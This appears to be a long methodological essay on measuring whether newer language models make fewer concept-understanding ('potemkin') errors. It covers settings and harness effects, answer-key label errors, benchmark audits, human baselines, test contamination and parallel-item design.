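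Koussios and colleagues found that the same effort label can stand for very different amounts of computation in different developers' models, so matching the labels doesn't solve the problem. Higher effort also doesn't always improve scores. On the hardest puzzles about finding the smallest number of moves, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 36.8% at medium effort and 7.8% at high.

Petri nets require long chains of exact steps, so extra computation probably helps more with them than with slant rhymes. The only way to find out how much effort matters in a concept test is to run the test at several effort levels.

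The harness can have a large effect too. Liu and Han cite Zheng and colleagues (2026), who ran one model in five harnesses and got scores spanning 27.4 points. One of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal version of its adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark, and 73.4% with the full version. Liu and Han conclude that such comparisons partly measure how well each harness was connected to the benchmark.

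Such large effects may be unusual. In their own experiments, Liu and Han ran seven models in three programming harnesses and found that swapping the harness changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. There were exceptions. The harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model, but led one of them by 14 points with another. A tester therefore can't assume that a harness will affect a new model the same way it affected an old one.

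A concept test needs much less software than a programming task, often just a prompt, a limit on answer length and a rule for finding the answer in the text, but mistakes in these can still ruin a score. One benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited limited answers to five tokens, which are words or parts of words. The service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected limits below 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3%, because letters in the error messages happened to match some of the correct answers. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%. Another benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break, which cut Qwen3.6 off while it was still reasoning. Removing that rule and allowing enough tokens for the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points. Limits that suited older models are especially likely to cause problems for newer ones that reason at length before answering.

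### Identical settings or best settings

A tester can use the same settings for every model or give each model the settings that suit it best. Using the same settings shows what happens when a user switches models and changes nothing else, while using each model's best settings comes closer to showing what it can do.

Using identical settings isn't always possible or sensible. GPT-4o has no control for reasoning effort, so the nearest match in a newer model may be to switch reasoning off. Koussios and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol on a quarter of their puzzles, and its score fell from 54.3% at medium effort to 25.7%, about what guessing would give. They still prompted it to reason step by step, and it sometimes wrote long explanations, but these didn't make up for the loss. Few people would use the newer model that way for such puzzles, so the comparison would be fair but not very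 informative. Other settings can't be matched at all. Koussios and colleagues left the sampling settings at each provider's default because not every provider offered an equivalent low-randomness setting.

When testers use each model's best settings, they may work harder to find them for one model than for the other. Someone who tries ten prompts on the new model and two on the old one will probably find a better prompt for the new one. Testers should try the same number of prompts on each model, using practice questions that don't appear in the test. If they pick a prompt by its score on the test, some of that score will be luck.

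It is best to report both results, along with how much text each model generated. If the failure rate falls only with the best settings, the newer model can avoid more of the failures, but users may have to pay for extra computation or change their prompts to benefit. If the rate falls in both results, the settings are less likely to explain the drop.

### Answers in the wrong format

Mancoridis and colleagues excluded classification answers that broke the required format, for example by leaving out the marker "ANSWER:". They may have excluded a nontrivial number, because the standard errors they report for the Reddit judgements are more consistent with about 70 scored answers per model than with the full 80, though formatting may not explain the gap.

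Excluding answers that break the format does little harm if every model loses the same small share of answers at random. But the share can change between generations, and a model may be more likely to break the format on questions it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and each gets 36 wrong. The older model breaks the format in 20 answers, 12 of them wrong, and the newer model never breaks it. The measured trend then depends on how the tester handles those 20 answers.

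| Treatment of the 20 answers | Older model's failure rate | Newer model's failure rate | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 24 of 80 (30%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | Worse |
| Count them all as wrong | 44 of 100 (44%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | Better |
| Read them by hand | 36 of 100 (36%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | No change |

On one task that Berriche and colleagues audited, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, and both were correct. The benchmark's scoring rule ignored the other 998 and gave the model 100%, whereas counting them as wrong would give it 0.2%.

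PetriBench counts unreadable answers as wrong. This stops a model from gaining by leaving hard questions unanswered, but it mixes failures to follow instructions with failures to solve the puzzle. That is a serious drawback in a test of comprehension, because a model can understand slant rhyme and still omit "ANSWER:". It is better for the tester to read unreadable answers by hand if there are few of them. If there are many, the tester can apply a more forgiving extraction rule to every model's saved answers. In either case, the tester should report the number of unreadable answers beside each model's score.

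### Models that no longer run

Developers withdraw old models, after which nobody can run them beside new ones. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) complained that OpenAI kept dated versions of its models available for only a few months, which made research that relied on them hard to reproduce.

Stored answers can partly replace a model that is no longer available. Berriche and colleagues distinguish between re-scoring, which applies a new rule to stored answers, and re-generation, which needs new answers from the model. Re-scoring is enough if the tester corrects the answer key, changes how to score unreadable answers or brings in new human graders. Stored answers can't show how the old model would have handled a reworded prompt, more reasoning effort or a question written later. They show how much its answers varied only if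 the tester asked each question several times.

Anyone with suitable hardware can keep running four of the original seven models, because Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek published the parameters of Llama-3.3, Qwen2-VL and the two DeepSeek models. The other three are available only as long as their developers offer them. Mancoridis and colleagues published their data and annotations, which should help later testers mark old and new answers together.

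For models that only the developer can run, the best precaution is to test each new model alongside the previous one while both are available. If a tester runs model A alongside B, and later B alongside C, B's results can be used to compare A with C even after A is no longer available. B's two results should agree. If they don't, something in the test has changed, and the tester should find out what before comparing A with C.

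### The 2023 dispute over prime numbers

In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that ChatGPT was getting worse, and a study seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number, such as 17,077, is prime. The March version was right about 97.6% of 500 numbers, and the June version about 2.4%.

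All 500 numbers were prime, so the test couldn't distinguish a model that recognises primes from one that calls every number prime. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, none with a prime factor below 30. The March version called nearly all of these prime too, while the June version called nearly every number composite. The main change was in which answer the model usually gave. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that, in the answers Chen and colleagues had published, the March version would list the possible divisors correctly and then state that none of them worked, without trying any.

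Chen and colleagues revised their study that October and added 500 composite numbers. Accuracy on the mixed set still fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The March version got about 70% of the composites right, far more than Narayanan and Kapoor had found, probably because Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About four in five of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which is easy to check. So the March version could tell some composites from primes, and Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that all the versions were "equally awful" seems fair only for harder numbers. The June version got 99.8% of the composites right, but only because it called almost every number composite.

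Much of the fall on the mixed set came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt, which told it to think step by step. The average response shrank from 638 characters in the March version to about four in the June version, just enough for "[No]". When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to 9.

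Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat every few months, while fine-tuning can easily change its behavior. In slides from October 2023, they added that users needed slightly different prompts to bring the capability out (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). That is plausible for these two versions, but confirming it would require finding a prompt that brought the June version back to 84%. The argument is weaker for current models, because developers now get much of their improvement from later stages of training.

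The same scoring made an older model, GPT-3.5, appear to improve, from 49.6% accuracy in March to 76.2% in June. In March it tended to write "[No]" first and then conclude through its reasoning that the number was prime, and the scoring counted the "[No]". By June it usually reasoned before answering.

The potemkin benchmark only partly controls for changes in how readily a model answers yes or no. Its literary and game-theory questions contain equal numbers of true and false examples, so favouring either answer does not raise a model's score. The Reddit questions are not balanced in this way, because the psychologists' judgements determined how many posts showed a bias. A newer model that says no more often could score higher or lower on them without understanding the biases any differently. Separate error rates for true and false examples would reveal the shift.

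## Checking the answer key and the human score

A failure rate can stop falling while models keep improving, because some of the labels (the answers in the key) are wrong. A model that answers one of those questions correctly is marked wrong. The label-error floor is the failure rate that a perfect model would still have because of these errors.

For yes/no questions, let e be the share of questions with a wrong label and p the share that the model really gets wrong. The model loses a mark when it is wrong and the label is right, which happens on p(1 − e) of the questions. It also loses one when it is right and the label is wrong, which happens on e(1 − p). If both are wrong they agree, and the model gets a mark it didn't earn. The observed error rate is therefore

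p(1 − e) + e(1 − p) = e + p(1 − 2e).

Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and the model is perfect, so e = 0.05 and p = 0. The raw rate is 0.05, and the scaled potemkin rate is double that, 0.10. The next table keeps e at 0.05 as the model improves.

| True error rate | Observed rate, raw | Observed rate, scaled | Share of counted errors due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 0.64 | 11% |
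| 10% | 14% | 0.28 | 32% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 0.14 | 72% |
| 0% | 5% | 0.10 | 100% |

When a model's true error rate falls from 10% to 2%, it has eliminated four fifths of its errors, but wrong labels in the answer key mean that its observed error rate only halves. The same few wrong labels hardly affect a weak model's score but account for most of a strong model's apparent errors.

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the key. This assumption can fail if the model and the labeler misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, or if the model saw the key during training. Either could bring the model's error rate below the floor, so a rate that low is a reason for suspicion.

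Generation and editing tasks have no labels, but their graders can still fail a good answer or pass a bad one. Of these two errors, only failing good answers keeps a perfect model's failure rate above zero. An impossible task also has this effect. If one of the nine game-theory prompts has conditions that no answer can meet, a perfect model will still fail 11% of that part of the test.

### The labels on the Reddit posts

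A program can check most of the game-theory labels in the potemkin benchmark, because it can calculate whether a payoff table has a given property. The labels on the Reddit posts are harder to check, since each is the majority vote of three psychologists. If each psychologist is wrong with probability r, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3r² − 2r³. That is 2.8% when r is 10%, and 10.4% when r is 20%.

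It is optimistic to assume that the three psychologists' errors were independent, since an unclear post is unclear to all of them. In one post from the survey, a 19-year-old complains that his girlfriend never lets him see her phone and "acts a little sus". The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, defined in the survey as assuming that selfish motives or hidden agendas drive other people while considering oneself relatively objective. He is suspicious, but he also worries that he isn't good enough for her. Either answer seems defensible, and a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. The paper's account of the survey doesn't include their rate of agreement.

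Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the 2025 results. The models disagreed with the Reddit labels about 35% of the time. Solving the formula for p gives (observed rate − e)/(1 − 2e), so the models' true error rate would be about 31% if 10% of the labels were wrong, and about 25% if 20% were wrong. Label errors would explain all of the disagreement only if about 35% of the labels were wrong. A successor that disagreed with the same labels only 12% of the time, though, might have little room left to improve. The Reddit labels may also measure something different from the rest of the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest classification error of the seven models in both literary techniques and game theory, but tied with Qwen2-VL for the highest on the Reddit posts.

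Another problem is that doubling the Reddit scores assumes that guessing gets half the answers wrong, but the key may not have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels. If a quarter of the labels are "yes", a model that always answers "no" gets 25% wrong, for a scaled rate of 0.50, and one that always answers "yes" gets 75% wrong, for a scaled rate of 1.50.

Mancoridis and colleagues don't give the split between "yes" and "no" labels in their paper, so a tester should count the labels in the published data before quoting a scaled rate. The best of the seven models got about 31% of the Reddit questions wrong. If either answer made up less than 31% of the labels, a program that always gave the other answer would have done better than all seven. If the split is uneven, the tester can calculate the error rate separately for the "yes" and "no" questions and average the two. Any model that ignores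 the posts will then have an error rate of about 50%, which is what the doubling assumes.

### What audits of other benchmarks found

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored highly. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. Of the 300 questions they sampled from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they removed 26 and relabelled one. One faulty question starts with ten cattle stalls and later mentions twenty.

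The effect of the cleaning varied widely, as three of the benchmarks show.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The pronoun test is the closest of the three to a test of comprehension, and nearly all the errors models made on it were real. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini, didn't recognize that "it" was the coffee.

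Cleaning also made it easier to see patterns in the remaining errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated correctly that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. Asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro worked out which came first and gave that one as its answer. When Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions in that form, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models got over 85% of them wrong. Developers have since replaced all these models, but the examples show why a tester shouldn't dismiss the last few errors on an old benchmark as noise.

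Harder benchmarks have faulty keys too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public projects, and automated tests decide whether a model's solution works. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI, which developed the benchmark, wondered whether the models or the tasks were to blame. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. The tests for one task require a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different name fails. Three experts had vetted every task before OpenAI released the benchmark, so review by three experts doesn't guarantee a correct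 key.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. Models fail faulty questions more often than sound ones, so faults are more common among failed questions than in the whole benchmark. In the earlier example, where 5% of the labels were wrong and the model's true error rate was 2%, wrong labels caused 72% of the model's failures. An auditor who looked only at those failures and applied the 72% to the whole key would greatly overestimate its 5% error rate.

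The number of faults found this way is still a minimum. Vendrow and colleagues point out that the method misses any faulty question on which all the models agreed with the key. For the same reason, more of the 362 unaudited tasks in SWE-bench Verified may be flawed, particularly if their tests accept bad solutions.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found similar problems there. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). Because these percentages are shares of all the public tasks, they can be compared with the 16% for SWE-bench Verified but not with the 59.4%.

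The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, although OpenAI estimates that only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so it must be possible to pass some of the broken tasks. Some tests accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Models may also meet an unfair test's requirements by guessing, or because those requirements appeared in their training data. Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a model's failure rate, and subtracting their share from that rate would give the wrong answer.

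The research institute Epoch AI has also had to correct errors in some of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. The potemkin key covers different material, so the figures from these audits can't be used as its error rate, but they make it unreasonable to assume that the rate is zero.

### How to relabel the questions

An audit has to examine the persistent items, because that is where wrong labels collect. It also needs a random sample of the other questions, to estimate how common wrong labels are in the whole set. The steps are as follows:

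1. Write down what counts as a correct label, and the rules for changing or removing one, before anyone looks at the questions.
2. Take all the persistent items and a random sample of the rest, and shuffle them together.
3. Have at least three new experts label each question independently, without seeing the old label, any model's answer or the reason for choosing the question.
4. Keep a label if the experts agree with it, correct it if they all reject it, and remove the question if they are divided or find it unclear.
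5. Apply every change to all models at once, including the saved answers of models that no longer run, and publish the results under the old key as well.

The written criterion matters because experts can disagree about the task as well as the answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) studies labels for false statements in models' answers. Some automatic labelling methods mark as false any statement that the reference answer doesn't support, so they penalise a model for adding something true. For the Reddit posts, the criterion should specify whether a writer has to show a bias clearly or only hint at it.

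Even with a clear criterion, people differ. Two annotators in that study independently labelled the same 300 answers and reached a kappa of 0.808. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Since somewhat under half of the answers contained false statements, the annotators agreed on roughly 90% of the 300 labels. If they were equally accurate and erred independently, each was wrong about 5% of the time, so the 5% in the worked example is realistic for one careful person. Valjakka and colleagues also found that automatic labels, including those from language models, agreed with a human annotator much less than the two people agreed with each other. A model can help find suspicious questions, but it shouldn't decide the labels alone.

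In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025), five reviewers scored one benchmark against 196 possible safeguards and agreed unanimously on 117. Most of the disagreements examined in the paper came from either a reviewer's error or a subjective assessment. Discussion can resolve an error, but if experts still disagree about a Reddit post after discussing it, the question has no single right answer and shouldn't count against any model.

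It is also important to hide from reviewers why each question was chosen. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro sensibly formed their own view of each task before they saw the automatic analysis. But they reviewed only flagged tasks, and people who expect to find faults may find more of them. Mixing in unflagged questions would show how often reviewers call those faulty too.

Each model answers 290 classification questions in the potemkin benchmark. Suppose 30 are persistent items and the experts reject 15 of those labels. They also check 65 of the other 260 questions and reject two labels, which suggests about eight wrong labels among the 260. The estimate for the whole key is then 23 wrong labels out of 290, or 8%, compared with 50% from the persistent items alone. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, so a larger sample would be better. After the corrections, about six wrong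 labels would remain among the 195 unchecked questions, which leaves a floor of about 2% on the measured error rate.

Removing questions for every model at once also avoids overstating the newest model's improvement. If a tester audits only the questions that the newest model fails, every correction can help that model, while wrong labels that count only against its predecessor stay in place. Relabelling can also introduce mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their relabelled mathematics questions with an earlier expert revision and found one case where an expert had changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

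### How to obtain a human score

A corrected key shows what a perfect model would score, but not how people would do. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't publish a human score. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* regrets this and guesses that people would probably not fail 20–30% of the time. That may be right, but nobody has measured the human failure rate on these questions.

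The participants should be people who can define the concepts, since the benchmark's central claim is about such people. Economics students could take the game-theory questions, literature students the poetry and psychology students the Reddit posts. They should first write a definition without help, and their failure rate should include only the concepts they defined correctly, as for the models. A random sample of the public would not test the benchmark's claim, because many people have never heard of accismus. Testing experts and students separately would be useful, because a large gap between their failure rates would suggest that the questions require more than a basic grasp of the concept.

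People should take the test under conditions as close to the models' as possible. They should see the same wording and side conditions and have no access to the internet or AI systems, which probably requires supervision. For the psychological biases, the models had to write an example that showed two biases and avoided a third. Someone who understands all three might still fail this task, and the human score would measure how often that happens. Markers should grade the human and model answers in one shuffled set without knowing who wrote which. People get tired and bored, so each participant should answer a manageable number of questions, with enough time and some reward for accuracy. The tester should report the spread between individuals as well as the average, because the gap between the average person and the best one may be larger than the gap between two model generations.

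The psychologists who labelled the Reddit posts can't simply serve as the human comparison, because their votes decided the answer key. Suppose each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. A panel member would then disagree with the majority on 16% of the labels, but an equally skilled psychologist from outside would disagree on 26%, because the outsider's errors add to those in the key. The models' 35% would then be only nine points worse than a professional's score. If each psychologist were wrong only 5% of the time, an outsider would disagree on under 6% of the labels, and the models would look far worse by comparison.

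Without a human score, the potemkin rates reveal less about how models differ from people. The 28% overall error rate in classification would be strong evidence of a weakness peculiar to models if people who passed the same definition test got 3% wrong, and weak evidence if they got 25% wrong. Comparing two model generations doesn't require a human score, since both face the same questions. But the score would help testers interpret a plateau. A model that stops improving at a 12% error rate matches people if they also get 12% wrong, but still does worse than people if they get 2% wrong. Testers need to collect people's answers only once, provided they save them and rescore them whenever the key changes.

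## Separating a gain in ability from exposure to the test

A newer model may do better on an old test only because its training data included the test or something very like it. This could happen with the potemkin benchmark, because Mancoridis and colleagues published their questions, labels and annotations in June 2025 on GitHub, which developers commonly use as a source of training data. The seven models in the original study predate the published files, but any model trained since then may have been trained on them.

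One of the study's safeguards also no longer works for newer models. Some of the poems came from recent competitions, and the researchers made sure that these were newer than the training data of every model they tested. A model trained on text from 2026 could have those poems in its training data.

### How a published test becomes easier

Contamination is the most direct way for a score to rise without a gain in ability. It affects classification most, because a model only has to recall a "yes" or "no" for each text. Generation has no answer key to memorise, but a model could still imitate a published answer that the graders accepted.

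Developers can search their training data for copied benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark questions for shared wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning. It was meant to find copies and close paraphrases, so training tasks of the same general kind as the benchmark questions could stay.

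Those remaining tasks can raise a score too. Developers may train a model for the test task by giving it practice on the same kind of question, without using the test questions themselves. The game-theory part of the potemkin benchmark suits this kind of training because a program can mark the answers. A developer could generate any number of payoff tables and reward the model for getting them right. The model's overall failure rate would fall, perhaps without any improvement on slant rhymes.

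A developer may also fix a much-discussed failure without fixing the wider weakness behind it. The poem for which GPT-4o suggested "soft" is the first figure in the potemkin paper, so it is the example people are most likely to repeat. If a developer added a few ABAB exercises to the fine-tuning data, the next model might supply "shout" and still get an ABBA poem wrong. One corrected example hardly affects a score based on hundreds of questions, but it can mislead people who judge progress by retrying famous failures. They would do better to change the poem and the rhyme scheme each time.

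### Writing parallel items

The main remedy is to write parallel items, which are new, unpublished questions with the same specification and difficulty as the old ones. A model can't have memorised their answers, so a gain that comes from memorising the old answers won't appear on the new questions.

A program can largely automate the writing of game theory questions, such as those on strict dominance. One strategy strictly dominates another if it pays the player more whatever the opponent does. Suppose the opponent has two choices, against which Top pays 5 and 4 and Bottom pays 3 and 2, respectively. Top strictly dominates Bottom because 5 is more than 3 and 4 is more than 2. A program can draw payoffs at random, make the two comparisons and label the table.

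False examples need more care, because many random tables break the rule so obviously that the new questions would be too easy. Starting from a true example and changing one number works better. If Top's payoffs are 5 and 2 instead of 5 and 4, the two strategies tie in one case, so Top no longer strictly dominates.

The game-theory generation prompts already come from templates, so a tester can fill in new values. But some templates allow few variations. The one for Pareto optimality calls for a three-by-three table with between one and five Pareto-optimal outcomes, so a new draw could easily repeat a published prompt. A four-by-four table would avoid repeats but make the task harder.

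New test questions about literary techniques need human writers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) shows how much work writing new questions by hand takes. The team built GSM1k, a parallel to the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems. Writers looked at three old problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps, without help from any language model. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 reached the final set.

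At that rate, replacing the potemkin benchmark's 120 literary classification questions would take about 210 drafts. Writers could see a few of the old examples for each concept and write equal numbers of true and false examples, including near misses such as a haiku with one syllable too many. A second expert would label each text without knowing what the writer intended. Collecting poems from new competitions would take less work, but a haiku contest's web page effectively labels every poem on it as a haiku, and the poems would remain unseen by models only until developers collect data for their next ones.

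The new questions also have to stay private. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k and promised to release it by June 2025. To test commercial models, they still had to send the problems to the developers' servers, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. Anyone who tests every new release will need a larger reserve.

### Checking that the questions are equally hard

A gap between scores on old and new questions is evidence of exposure only if the new questions are no harder. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), a critique of benchmarks, cites a test on which GPT-4 answered 65% of published physics questions correctly but only 26% of freshly generated ones. Fodor takes this as a sign of extensive contamination. It may be, but unless the two sets are compared for difficulty, we can't tell how much of the 39-point gap comes from memory.

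The best check uses models trained before the old test appeared. They can't have seen either set, so if they do worse on the new questions, the new questions must be harder. GSM8K appeared in 2021, and Zhang and colleagues evaluated only two models trained on earlier data, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B. Both did about equally well on the two sets. This is weak evidence that the sets are equally hard, because models of that age solve so few such problems that a difference in difficulty might not show.

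The researchers therefore also tested people. Nineteen people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.1 old ones and 4.4 new ones.

If anything, the new problems were slightly easier, perhaps partly because the second solver had removed unclear ones. Vendrow and colleagues, by contrast, found many faulty questions in GSM8K. A cleaner answer key lowers the failure rate on the new set and can hide an effect of exposure, so it makes sense to correct the old key before comparing the two sets.

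The difficulty of new questions is easier to check for the potemkin benchmark, because testers can still run the four original models whose parameters were published. Those models got between 24% and 33% of the classification questions wrong, so their error rate on new questions could be higher or lower. If it is about the same, the two sets are about equally difficult. The tester should compare each subject separately, because easier payoff tables could offset harder poems in the average.

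### Splitting the fall in two

Suppose the older model fails 28% of the questions in both sets, and its successor does better on both.

| | Old questions | Parallel items |
|---|---|---|
| Older model's failure rate | 28% | 28% |
| Newer model's failure rate | 10% | 22% |
| Fall | 18 points | 6 points |

The failure rate fell 18 points on the old questions but only 6 points on questions that the newer model can't have seen. Looking only at the old questions would overstate the improvement threefold.

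The calculation still works if the new questions are a little harder, because the tester compares each set with its own starting point. If the failure rate on the parallel items falls from 32% to 26%, the drop is still 6 points. A large difference in difficulty can make the comparison unreliable, since a point gained on hard questions may not mean the same as a point gained on easy ones.

The 12 points include the effect of anything that helps only with the published questions, whether the model memorised the answers or its developer corrected particular failures. The 6 points may include the effect of training for the test task, because practice on payoff tables helps with new tables too. Both figures need a margin of error, especially the smaller one.

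The split also assumes that the older model had not seen the old questions. If two models from 2026 had both seen them, the failure rate could fall by the same amount on both sets from one model to the next, even though both models' scores on the old questions were inflated. It is therefore worth including at least one model from before June 2025 in every comparison.

### How much exposure has mattered

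In the GSM1k study, the worst-affected models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the affected models kept most of their ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. They measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the old problems, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. Models with a larger score gap between the two sets tended to assign higher probability, but the link was modest and had clear exceptions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data and showed hardly any gap. Another model had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability.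 Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual reasoning steps, which may have taught it how to solve such problems without showing it the problems themselves. Checking the training data for test questions therefore can't establish whether a score is inflated.

These results are from 2024. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from programming, using results on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in which OpenAI had found many flawed tasks. It counts a task as contaminated for a given model if the project's code appears to have been in the model's training data and the correct fix was already in the project's public code when that training data ended. To test the first condition, the researchers show the model the start of distinctive passages and see whether it completes them with rare words from the project. On three models with known training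 data, this method was good at telling contaminated tasks from clean ones.

Wu and colleagues then recalculated the models' scores without the contaminated tasks. They report the relative fall, or the drop as a share of the original score. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their published counts.

| Model and release date | Solved, all tasks | Solved, clean tasks | Relative fall | Fall in points | Fall after matching difficulty |
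|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 7.4 | 4.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better and are less affected by contamination. The relative falls in score exaggerate the difference between models. GPT-4 lost 9.5 points and GPT-5 lost 7.4, which are similar losses, but GPT-4's is a much larger share of its score because that score was only 22.4%.

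The clean tasks are also harder on average. Tasks that would take an experienced engineer at least an hour make up 9% of the full benchmark but 15% of the clean tasks for GPT-5. The last column adjusts for this by using the score each model would have had on the clean tasks if it had kept its usual success rate at each level of difficulty. The remaining gap is 7.1 points for GPT-4 and 4.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5 has only 149 clean tasks, so its gap could be due to chance.

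The results are less reassuring when measured as failure rates. GPT-5 failed 28.2% of all tasks and 35.6% of the clean ones, so the full benchmark understated its failure rate on clean tasks by about a fifth. GPT-4 failed 77.6% and 87.1%, so its rate was understated by about a ninth. Part of each gap reflects the harder mix of tasks in the clean set, but a few memorised answers can distort a model's failure rate more as that rate gets smaller.

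The trend was also less regular on Multi-SWE-bench, a second programming benchmark. The relative fall was 9.9% for o1, released in September 2024, and 55.9% for Llama-4, released seven months later. However, Llama-4 had solved only 20 tasks to begin with. The study covers no model released after August 2025. Its method relies on the public history of code, so it can't be applied to poems or Reddit posts, and anyone testing concepts still needs parallel items.

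### When practice counts as learning

Parallel items remove the benefit of memorised answers but not the benefit of practice on the same kind of task, which can be large. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and the newer ones no longer had a significant lead.

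A further experiment suggests that much of newer models' lead on MMLU came from practice with the format. Newer models had no advantage on the standard forms of ARC, which tests science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Those forms check which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. A large advantage appeared when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does. Newer models also lost their advantage on MMLU when its questions were changed to the continuation form. Leaked answers would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

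The models in this study were small by current standards, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not hold for today's models, but the method is still useful. A tester could give Llama-3.3 and a newer open model the same practice at classifying examples of other literary techniques, then run the potemkin questions. This requires enough practice material, which is scarce for techniques like accismus, and permission to train the model, which developers of commercial models may not give.

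One can object that none of this is a reason to discount the newer model's score. A student who practises a hundred slant rhymes has learned slant rhyme, and that isn't cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training for the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up.

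The objection is right about slant rhyme, since users benefit if a model has become better at new slant rhymes, however it happened. But the benchmark uses 32 concepts as a sample of all the concepts a model can define, and practice can improve a model's performance on those 32 without improving it on the rest. Fodor points to the same problem with IQ tests, where practising the tasks raises people's scores but makes the scores worse at predicting how they do on other tasks.

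A gain reflects ability rather than exposure to the test if it transfers to unfamiliar concepts, but choosing those concepts takes some judgement. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents learn from earlier business tasks, describes two problems. If the training tasks already demonstrate the test procedure, an improvement may only show that the model reused a template. If they have nothing in common with the test, a lack of improvement shows little, because there was nothing to transfer. To avoid both problems, *GDPevo* spreads simple rules across the training tasks and combines them in new ways in the test.

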